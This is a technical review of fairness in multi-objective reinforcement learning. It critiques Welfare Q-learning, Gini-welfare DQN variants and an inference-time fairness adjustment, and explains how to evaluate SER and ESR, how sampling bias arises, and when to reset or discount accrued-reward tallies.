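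Under max-min and Nash welfare, the changes in welfare stay at zero until everyone has received something, which can slow learning. Park and colleagues attribute the poor results of max-min DQN in the maze to a similar problem. Its estimates started at zero, and the lowest component of its target became positive only when the agent collected both types of item, which rarely happened early in training.

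### Welfare Q-learning

A table that covers every accrued reward can be enormous. Welfare Q-learning, the algorithm of Fan and colleagues, avoids this by storing one vector Q(s, a) for each state and action, whatever happened before. Each episode proceeds as follows:

1. Set the accrued reward c and the step number t to zero.
2. In state s, take the action with the highest W(c + γᵗQ(s, a)), or a random action with probability ε.
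3. Observe the reward r and the next state s′, and find the action a* with the highest W(γQ(s′, a*)).
4. Move Q(s, a) part of the way towards r + γQ(s′, a*).
5. Add γᵗr to c and 1 to t, then return to step 2 unless the episode has ended.

Step 2 includes the accrued reward but step 3 does not, so the agent acts by one rule and learns by another. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a sure (3.5, 3.5) and a route that gives (4, 0) and then offers (0, 4) or (2, 2). On that route, the agent correctly takes (0, 4) in step 2 but learns from (2, 2) in step 3, so the route's value in the table is still (6, 2).

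| First choice | Value in the table | Score of that value (max-min, Nash, Gini) | Total the agent would actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure return | (3.5, 3.5) | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | (3.5, 3.5) |
| Route through (4, 0) | (6, 2) | 2, 3.46, 3.33 | (4, 4) |

The agent therefore takes the sure return under all three functions. More exploration doesn't help, because step 4 uses a* rather than the action the agent took. Even if the agent often tries the other route and ends with (4, 4), the table keeps the value (6, 2).

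The loss can be much larger. If the route gives (99, 0) and then offers (0, 99) or (1, 1), its table entry under both max-min and Nash welfare is (100, 1), which scores 1 under max-min and 10 under Nash. The agent would therefore prefer a sure (11, 11) to an attainable (99, 99). The Gini function avoids this particular mistake because it scores (0, 99) at 33 and (1, 1) at 1.

Adding the accrued reward in step 3 would fix these examples but not the general problem. When an agent can reach the same state with different accrued rewards, the best continuation may differ, and one table entry can't store both continuations.

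#### Convergence

Fan and colleagues' proof that the table always converges has a gap. They treat steps 3 and 4 as an operation that turns one table into another, and argue that it shrinks the largest difference between any two tables to at most γ times its previous size. This is true when a* maximises a single number, but here a* maximises welfare, so a tiny change in the table can switch a* to an action with a completely different vector.

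A one-state problem shows that the claim itself is false. Let two actions give (1, 0) and (0, 1) at every step, forever, with γ = 0.9. If the table settled with the first action as a*, that action would be worth (10, 0), and the second would be worth (0, 1) + 0.9 × (10, 0) = (9, 1). But (9, 1) has higher welfare than (10, 0) under all three functions, so a* would be the second action instead. By symmetry, the table can't settle with the second action as a* either. If we apply the update repeatedly, the value of a* ends up alternating between (5.26, 4.74) and (4.74, 5.26).

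With a shrinking learning rate, the estimates might still settle near an average of these values, but that would need a different proof. The agent may also do well even if the estimates don't converge. In this problem, it correctly serves whoever is behind at step 2.

When the table does converge, Fan and colleagues show that Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then choosing greedily without regard to past rewards. They state that this doesn't guarantee optimality. In our first example, (6, 2) is the correct value of that memoryless plan, but the agent wouldn't follow it.

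Welfare Q-learning has another limitation when rewards are random. It uses the welfare function only to rank vectors, so replacing the geometric mean with its logarithm never changes its choices. But the replacement can change the ESR optimum, as in the earlier choice between a sure 4 each and a gamble in which both people receive 1 or both receive 9. The algorithm stores (5, 5) for the gamble and always chooses it, although the sure return is better under log welfare. It therefore can't be optimal for both versions of the objective.

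#### Experiments

Fan and colleagues tested the algorithm with Nash welfare in their taxi environment and in a grid world where resources appear and disappear at random. They compared it with the best fixed weights they could find, a rotation among policies that each serve one objective, and an agent that used the same table but ignored accrued rewards when acting. They averaged the results over 50 runs.

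Welfare Q-learning had the highest average Nash welfare in both environments. In the taxi world it beat the agent that ignored accrued rewards, so step 2 helped even though both agents used the same table. The rotation came close in the taxi world once a search had set it to switch policies every 227 steps. It did worse in the grid world, where it passed by useful resources while pursuing another type. Learning took longer with more people.

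These results show that the algorithm can be a useful heuristic, but the experiments did not compare it with a learner that has the accrued reward in its state. Reward-Aware Value Iteration later beat it in the taxi environment, but had the advantage of being given the transition probabilities.

### One network for many welfare weights

A designer who doesn't yet know the right Gini weights may want a learner that covers many of them. Siddique and colleagues (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2025) train a single Q-network that takes the weights as an input, so users can choose them after training. These weights can express how much inequality matters but not whose return matters more, because the Gini function assigns them by rank. For example, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are equivalent once sorted.

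*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* supports its algorithms with three propositions. In the first, Siddique and colleagues claim that the convex coverage set always contains a policy with the highest Gini welfare. This set contains the policies that maximise a weighted sum of returns for at least one choice of weights. The claim is true if the set includes mixtures, but not if it includes only deterministic policies. Of the earlier policies worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), only the first two maximise a weighted sum, but the third has the highest Gini score. If mixtures are allowed, the even mixture of the first two also belongs to the set and has a higher Gini score than all three.

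The proof doesn't account for this because it finds the best policy for each ordering of the weights separately. Here (10, 0) is best for one ordering and (0, 10) for the other. The Gini score is the lower of the two weighted sums, and neither policy maximises it.

According to the second proposition, some history-dependent policy has at least as much welfare as the best stationary one. The text calls this welfare "higher", but the inequality allows equality, and every stationary policy is also a history-dependent policy that ignores the past. Because the proposition applies the Gini function to average discounted returns, no history-dependent policy can do strictly better than the best stationary stochastic one.

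The paper's example doesn't show a need for memory either. The agent has received (10, 0) and chooses between (0, 10) and (5, 5), with a weight of 0.8 on the lower reward and 0.2 on the higher. Counting only future rewards, (5, 5) is better by 5 to 2, but counting all rewards, (0, 10) is better by 10 to 7. A stationary policy can always choose (0, 10) in that state. The example does show why a learner shouldn't compare future rewards alone.

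The third proposition, that some stochastic policy is at least as good as every deterministic one, is also true by definition. Whether randomizing is strictly better depends on the problem. It raises the Gini score from 1 to 1.5 in White's example but does not raise it in the choice between (4, 0) and (0, 1).

#### The three algorithms

The first algorithm, F-MDQ, uses Gini welfare to select actions in its backups, as the Gini version of DQN does. The second, FN-MDQ, adds the accrued reward to the network's input. The third, FNS-MDQ, also samples its actions from a learned distribution.

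As written, the formulas for the last two do not fully use these additions. FN-MDQ's network takes the accrued reward as input, but its backup picks the action with the highest Gini score of future returns alone. In the example above, it would choose (5, 5) even with perfect estimates. To correct this, the backup would have to add the accrued reward to the estimates before applying the Gini function, as step 2 of Welfare Q-learning does.

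FNS-MDQ multiplies each action's vector by the action's probability, applies the Gini function to each result and adds up the scores. This gives the average of the actions' welfare, whereas SER requires the welfare of their average vector. For (10, 0) and (0, 10), the formula gives 3.33 whatever the probabilities, even though an even mix is worth 5 under SER.

Siddique and colleagues tested the algorithms with five random seeds on three tasks: the conservation task, a grid world with three types of resource, and an online shop that chooses which of seven products to advertise. On every task, all three new algorithms had higher Gini scores than the comparison algorithms, which learn sets of policies without aiming for fairness. FNS-MDQ did best on the conservation and grid-world tasks.

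Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that a set of policies matches or exceeds. In the resource task, FNS-MDQ scored 24.4 on this measure, FN-MDQ 20.4 and F-MDQ 16.9, compared with 17.5 for the best of the other algorithms. In the advertising task, the algorithms' scores differed by much less than the variation between runs.

The improvements are hard to attribute to memory or to fair randomisation. FNS-MDQ also collected more resources in total, so it may have explored better. Its returns in the resource task were also less equal than those of the other two. A comparison with Gini-PPO, which optimises SER directly, would have been more informative about fairness.

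### Adjusting a policy after training

The inference-time method of Siddique and colleagues, published in August 2026, starts from an agent trained on total reward and leaves its network unchanged. A separate critic, QFair, learns to estimate how much welfare each action will add, given the state and the accrued reward. The method then multiplies the original probability of each action by exp(λQ), where Q is QFair's estimate and λ sets the strength of the adjustment, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

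Suppose the agent has received (4, 0) and must choose between (0, 4) and (2, 2). Both add 4 to the total, so the original policy may choose each with probability 1/2. Under max-min, (0, 4) adds 4 to welfare and (2, 2) adds 2. With λ = 1, the probability of (0, 4) rises to e⁴/(e⁴ + e²) ≈ 0.88, and with λ = 3 it rises to about 0.998.

In practice, Siddique and colleagues first rescale the critic's estimates to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across actions. With two actions, the estimates always become 1 and −1, whether the difference in welfare was 2 or 0.002. The rescaling keeps the calculation stable but makes the adjustment as strong for trivial differences as for important ones.

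#### The criterion it optimises

The paper states an SER objective and rejects ESR, arguing that it can't ensure fairness. But its critic learns from changes in welfare, which add up over an episode to that episode's welfare, so their expected total is ESR. The paper derives this correctly in its central theorem but then calls it equivalent to SER. The two are equivalent only in special cases, such as when every episode has the same outcome.

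In White's example with a single choice, all three actions have the same Gini score, so the critic provides no signal to change the original policy, even if that policy always takes (3, 0). For the conservation task, however, Siddique and colleagues report the Gini welfare of average returns, which is SER, so they test on a different criterion from the one they train for.

The published algorithm also discounts the changes in welfare a second time if γ is below 1. With γ = 0.9, it would rank a total of (1, 1) now above a total of (1.05, 1.05) a step later, although the second total is already discounted.

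#### Results

On the conservation task, the adjusted policies had the most equal populations. Their welfare scores were similar to, and sometimes better than, those of agents trained for Gini welfare. The other two tasks were a maze with three types of resource and a field with four crops. The table shows the results for PPO. The inequality measure is close to 1 when nearly all the reward comes from one type.

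| Task | Policy | Total reward | Inequality | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Original | 290 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| Maze | Adjusted | 296 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Maze | Trained for Gini welfare | 280 | 0.29 | 57.05 |
| Crops | Original | 700 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Crops | Adjusted | 804 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Crops | Trained for Gini welfare | 483 | 0.28 | 52.12 |

The adjustment reduced inequality without lowering the total, but it barely helped the worst-off objective. Training for Gini welfare helped that objective far more, but it reduced total reward slightly in the maze and greatly in the crop task. It also wasn't reliable with every algorithm, as Gini-A2C left one crop with a return of 0.00.

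The method's design probably explains much of this. The adjusted policy can't take an action that the original policy never takes. The critic also assumes the agent will return to roughly its original behaviour after the current action. If a neglected crop is five steps away and the original policy would turn back after one, the first step towards it appears to add no welfare. A designer who can't retrain the agent may still find the method useful when a single action can correct an imbalance, but not when fairness requires a long detour.

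## Testing and deploying a fair policy

Before relying on a trained policy, a designer should run it for many episodes and record what each person receives. The N return vectors, G₁ to G_N, give estimates of both criteria:

estimated SER = W((G₁ + … + G_N)/N)

estimated ESR = (W(G₁) + … + W(G_N))/N

By Jensen's inequality, the estimated SER can't be lower than the estimated ESR, so a lower value means the code has a bug. If the SER is much higher, people's average returns are more balanced than their returns in single episodes. Reporting both scores also avoids confusion about names. In their work on fair Pareto-optimal policies, Siddique and colleagues describe the method of Fan and colleagues as optimising SER, but in their work on inference-time alignment they describe it as optimising expected welfare, which is ESR.

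### Small samples underestimate SER

The ESR estimate is correct on average for any number of episodes. The SER estimate is too low on average, because the sample average varies and the welfare function is concave. Suppose a policy flips a coin in each episode to decide which of two people gets all 10 units. Its true SER is 5 under all three welfare functions. The table shows the average SER estimate from a test.

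| Episodes in the test | Max-min | Gini (2/3, 1/3) | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.33 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.77 | 4.59 | 4.72 |
| 100 | 4.60 | 4.87 | 4.97 |
| 1,000 | 4.87 | 4.96 | 5.00 |

With one episode, the SER estimate equals the ESR estimate, and it approaches the true SER as the number of episodes grows. The 3.77 is the same binomial average as for an agent that flips a coin at each of ten steps. Under max-min, the average error is about 4/√N, so reducing it to 0.01 takes about 160,000 episodes. Under Nash welfare, the error is about 2.5/N, which shrinks much faster. Max-min is slower because it has a kink where two people are equally well off, and this policy's true average lies at that kink.

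This bias works against randomised policies. A policy that always returns (4, 4) scores 4 however short the test is, so a ten-episode test will tend to rank it above the coin flip, even though the coin flip has the higher SER. The designer can check for bias by estimating the SER on each half of the episodes and comparing the average of the two with the estimate from the full test. For the coin flip under max-min, 100 episodes give 4.60 on average, while two halves of 50 give 4.44. A clear gap like this means a longer test would probably give a higher score.

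*Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm* (2021) proves that policy-gradient training has a similar bias. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* shows that with B episodes per update, the bias is at most of order 1/√B, or 1/B if the welfare function is smooth enough. These results don't cover max-min or Gini welfare when two people are equally well off, because the weights change discontinuously there.

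Software defaults can distort a test further. The standard test function in the Stable-Baselines3 library runs ten episodes by default and sets its "deterministic" option to true, which replaces random choices with the policy's most probable action. The policy that takes (4, 0) with probability 0.2 and (0, 1) otherwise has a max-min SER of 0.8, but with this setting the test always takes (0, 1) and reports 0. MORL-Baselines, a library for multi-objective learning, has a separate test function for agents that use accrued rewards. It returns the reward vector of one episode, so a designer can call it repeatedly and compute both scores. But its default scoring function is a weighted sum, so the designer has to supply the welfare function.

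Researchers usually train several copies of an agent with different random seeds, and they should compute the SER for each copy before averaging across copies. If half the copies always serve A and the other half always serve B, averaging the return vectors first gives (5, 5), even though every copy has a max-min SER of 0. Agents also shouldn't explore during test episodes. Siddique and colleagues (2020) ran their policies 50 times after training and took the Gini welfare of the average vector. For the coin flip, this would give 4.81 on average, which is close to 5. In the paper on Pareto-optimal policies, the scores come from the last 50 episodes of training, when the agents may still have been exploring.

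### Comparisons that locate a fault

A low score alone doesn't show whether the agent lacks memory, fails to randomise or simply needs more training. Training the same learner with and without the accrued reward in its state can help distinguish these causes. In the two-trip shift, adding the accrued reward should raise the max-min ESR from 2 to 4. Under SER with discounted returns, a learner that can randomise has nothing to gain from seeing the accrued reward. If its SER rises when the accrued reward is added, the version without it probably trained badly or failed to find the right probabilities. In a task with a deadline, the agent may also be using the accrued reward to track time.

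Nothing else should differ between the two versions. Siddique and colleagues treat FN-MDQ's better performance than F-MDQ as evidence that memory helps, but the two algorithms also use different formulas in their backups. The state in the resource-gathering task also already includes how many of each resource the agent has collected. These counts gave F-MDQ information about which resource was lagging, even without the accrued reward.

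If adding the accrued reward makes no difference, the learner may have failed to use it. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) simulate a shop that bakes one doughnut per step and has five customers, each of whom is at the counter 80% of the time. The agent decides who gets the doughnut, and wastes it if that customer is away. After each step, the agent's reward is zero if it wasted the doughnut, and otherwise the sum over all customers of log(1 + doughnuts that customer has received so far).

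The FairQCM algorithm makes use of the fact that the totals don't affect who comes to the counter. After each real step, it creates up to 32 imaginary copies in which every customer already had one or two more doughnuts, and calculates the reward for each copy. FairQCM achieved higher welfare than an ordinary deep Q-network that stored the same totals. Both had the same information, so the gap came from how well they learned. Some of the gap may be due to batch size, since FairQCM used 2,048 experiences per update and the ordinary network used 64.

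A second comparison needs only one trained policy. The designer tests it first with actions sampled from its probabilities, then with the most probable action every time. Under SER, a higher score with sampling means the policy relies on randomness, so it must sample after deployment too. If always taking the most probable action scores higher, the randomness is probably left over from exploration or an entropy bonus. Under ESR, some deterministic policy is optimal once the state includes the accrued reward and the time left. If sampling still scores higher, the state may lack information or training may be incomplete.

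Siddique and colleagues suggest that the traffic task calls for randomness. They could have tested this without changing the learning algorithm by running the same Gini-PPO policy with and without random action selection.

The designer can also try the learner on problems with known answers. The table uses max-min welfare and four examples from earlier sections.

| Problem | Criterion | Correct score | Typical wrong score | Likely cause |
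|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose once among (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) | SER | 1.5 | 1 | The agent doesn't randomise |
| Start in X with (10, 0) or (4, 4), or in Y with (0, 10) or (4, 4) | SER | 5 | 4 | The learner judges each state separately |
| Two-trip shift | ESR | 4 | 2 | The policy ignores the accrued reward |
| Take (3.5, 3.5), or take (4, 0) and then choose (0, 4) or (2, 2) | ESR | 4 | 3.5 | The backup ignores the accrued reward |

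In the problem with X and Y, 4 is the correct score under ESR, so a learner that reaches it may be optimising ESR by mistake. These problems are small enough to calculate the scores exactly from the policy's action probabilities, which avoids the sampling bias.

### Rewards after training ends

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose policy depends on accrued rewards still needs rewards after training to keep its tally up to date, unlike an ordinary agent with a fixed policy. This is easy in a video game, a simulator or online trading, where the training rewards remain available. It is harder for robots that fold clothes or handle fluids, because engineers may train them with thermal cameras, motion-capture systems and accelerometers that measure success, and then deploy them without this equipment. Even if they keep the sensors, one may fail. An agent trained in a simulator can have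 a similar problem if its rewards depended on internal variables that nobody can measure in the real world.

Vamplew and Foale suggest training a second model to predict the rewards. This is easier than learning a reward function from human preferences, because training provides examples of the true rewards. But the model predicts an average, and under ESR the average may leave out information the agent needs.

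Their example adds a choice to the two-trip shift. The taxi can accept the shift, in which the dispatcher assigns the first trip at random, or take another job that always gives (3, 3). After the first trip, the true tally is (4, 0) or (0, 4), but the model predicts (2, 2) in both cases.

| Rewards used in training | Rewards used after deployment | Taxi's first choice | Max-min ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
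| True | True | Two-trip shift | 4 |
| True | Predicted | Two-trip shift | 2 |
| Predicted | Predicted | Other job | 3 |

A taxi trained on true rewards accepts the shift because it has learned that it can even out the trips. If it then receives only predicted rewards, its tally is (2, 2), which never occurred in training, and whatever it does will be wrong half the time. A taxi trained on predicted rewards learns that the shift leads to a predicted total of (6, 2) or (2, 6), which scores 2, so it takes the other job. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend training on predicted rewards if the true ones won't be available after deployment.

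This advice can fail if the agent is also scored on predictions. Suppose an option gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and then ends the episode. The predicted return is (2, 2), which scores 2, but the true ESR is 0. An agent scored on predictions would prefer this option to a sure (1, 1). It would be safer to give the policy the predicted tally as input during training but score its episodes with the true rewards. The agent would then choose correctly in both examples.

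Vamplew and Foale also suggest borrowing methods from problems in which an agent has extra information only during training. Some of these methods train a fully informed policy and then teach a second policy to imitate it. Simple imitation would fail here. The informed taxi always accepts the two-trip shift, so its imitator would accept it too, but without knowing which side to serve next, and would score 2.

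It may be better to record where the first trip ended in the state that follows it. The reward model can use that state, so its prediction would then be exact. If the tally is lost during a shift, flipping a coin for the second trip is a reasonable fallback, because it at least keeps the SER at 4.

### When to clear the tally

So far the accrued reward has started at zero in every episode. A deployed system may run for years, so the designer has to decide when each episode ends. Suppose two customers, A and B, have the following totals, and the next trip should go to whoever has less.

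| When the system clears the tally | A's total | B's total | Who gets the next trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1 | 2 | A |
| Every month | 9 | 5 | B |
| Never | 40 | 60 | A |

The customers' history is the same in every row, but who counts as worse off depends on the window. The window in deployment should also match the one in training. Training with daily resets exposes a policy only to small totals, so it may behave unpredictably with a monthly tally.

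*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) warns that fairness over a long history doesn't guarantee fairness over shorter parts of it, or vice versa. For example, a taxi that serves only A in odd months and only B in even months is fair over a year but not in any single month. Now suppose the taxi makes three trips a day and the system resets its tally every night. The best possible daily split is 2 to 1. If the taxi always breaks ties in A's favour, each day's split is optimal under max-min welfare, but after 30 days A has had 60 trips and B only 30. With a monthly tally, both would have had 45.

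*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that when fairness has a single deadline, an algorithm can be fair up to that fixed number of decisions and biased from then on. It therefore also studies a periodic requirement that, at regular intervals, the rates of favourable decisions for two groups differ by no more than a set threshold.

Fairness can be checked often without resetting the running totals. Alamdari and colleagues compare two plans for sending 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 doses a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for two months. The other sends each country 10,000 doses every month. Both countries end up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but the worse-off country's running total at the end of each month averages 15,000 under the first plan and 25,000 under the second. They call a score based only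 on the final totals "long-term" fairness and one based on regular checks "periodic" fairness. "Anytime" fairness checks after every step, and "bounded" fairness checks after chosen events, such as every million doses. All four are forms of ESR when applied to a policy, because each history is scored before averaging across histories.

#### Forgetting gradually

A hard reset treats yesterday's rewards as irrelevant just after midnight, while a tally that never resets can give too much weight to the distant past. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose shrinking the old tally Z a little at each step before adding the new reward:

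Z ← γₚZ + r.

Here γₚ lies between 0 and 1. A reward loses half its weight after about 7 steps if γₚ = 0.9 and after about 69 steps if γₚ = 0.99. Ordinary discounting does the reverse and gives early rewards the most weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward at step 50 counts for 0.5% as much as one at the start, so later rewards soon do almost nothing to correct an ordinary discounted tally that never resets.

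Kumar and Yeoh give the example of Alice, who uses a service alone for ten steps before Bob joins. If Alice receives one unit per step, a max-min agent that counts all past units in full then gives Bob the next ten. Alice could reasonably object, because there was nobody to share with during those first ten steps. If past units are instead discounted by γₚ = 0.9 per step, Alice's tally is 6.5 when Bob arrives and shrinks while Bob's grows, so Bob gets only five units in a row. Clearing both tallies when Bob joins would give neither of them priority.

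Another experiment tested whether gradual forgetting makes learning easier. At each step, a PPO agent gave two resources to two of ten people. Two of the ten consistently got more value from the resources than the others did. Each agent trained for a million steps, with ten runs per setting. An agent with undiscounted totals did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but in 10,000-step episodes it was no fairer than an agent without memory. Agents with discounted totals still learned fair policies at that length. Nash welfare required only γₚ = 0.9, while max-min welfare required 0.99, probably because its rewards guide the learner less often.

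Kumar and Yeoh attribute the failure to totals that grow without limit, but under max-min and Gini welfare an agent can limit this growth without forgetting anything. Adding the same amount to everyone's total doesn't change the best action under these two functions, though it can under Nash welfare. So the agent can subtract the lowest total from everyone's and store only the differences, which stay small as long as it treats people fairly. Alamdari and colleagues include this kind of memory in their experiments, but Kumar and Yeoh compare only full totals, discounted tallies and no memory. Their results therefore don't show that an agent has to forget the past to learn max-min fairness over long periods.
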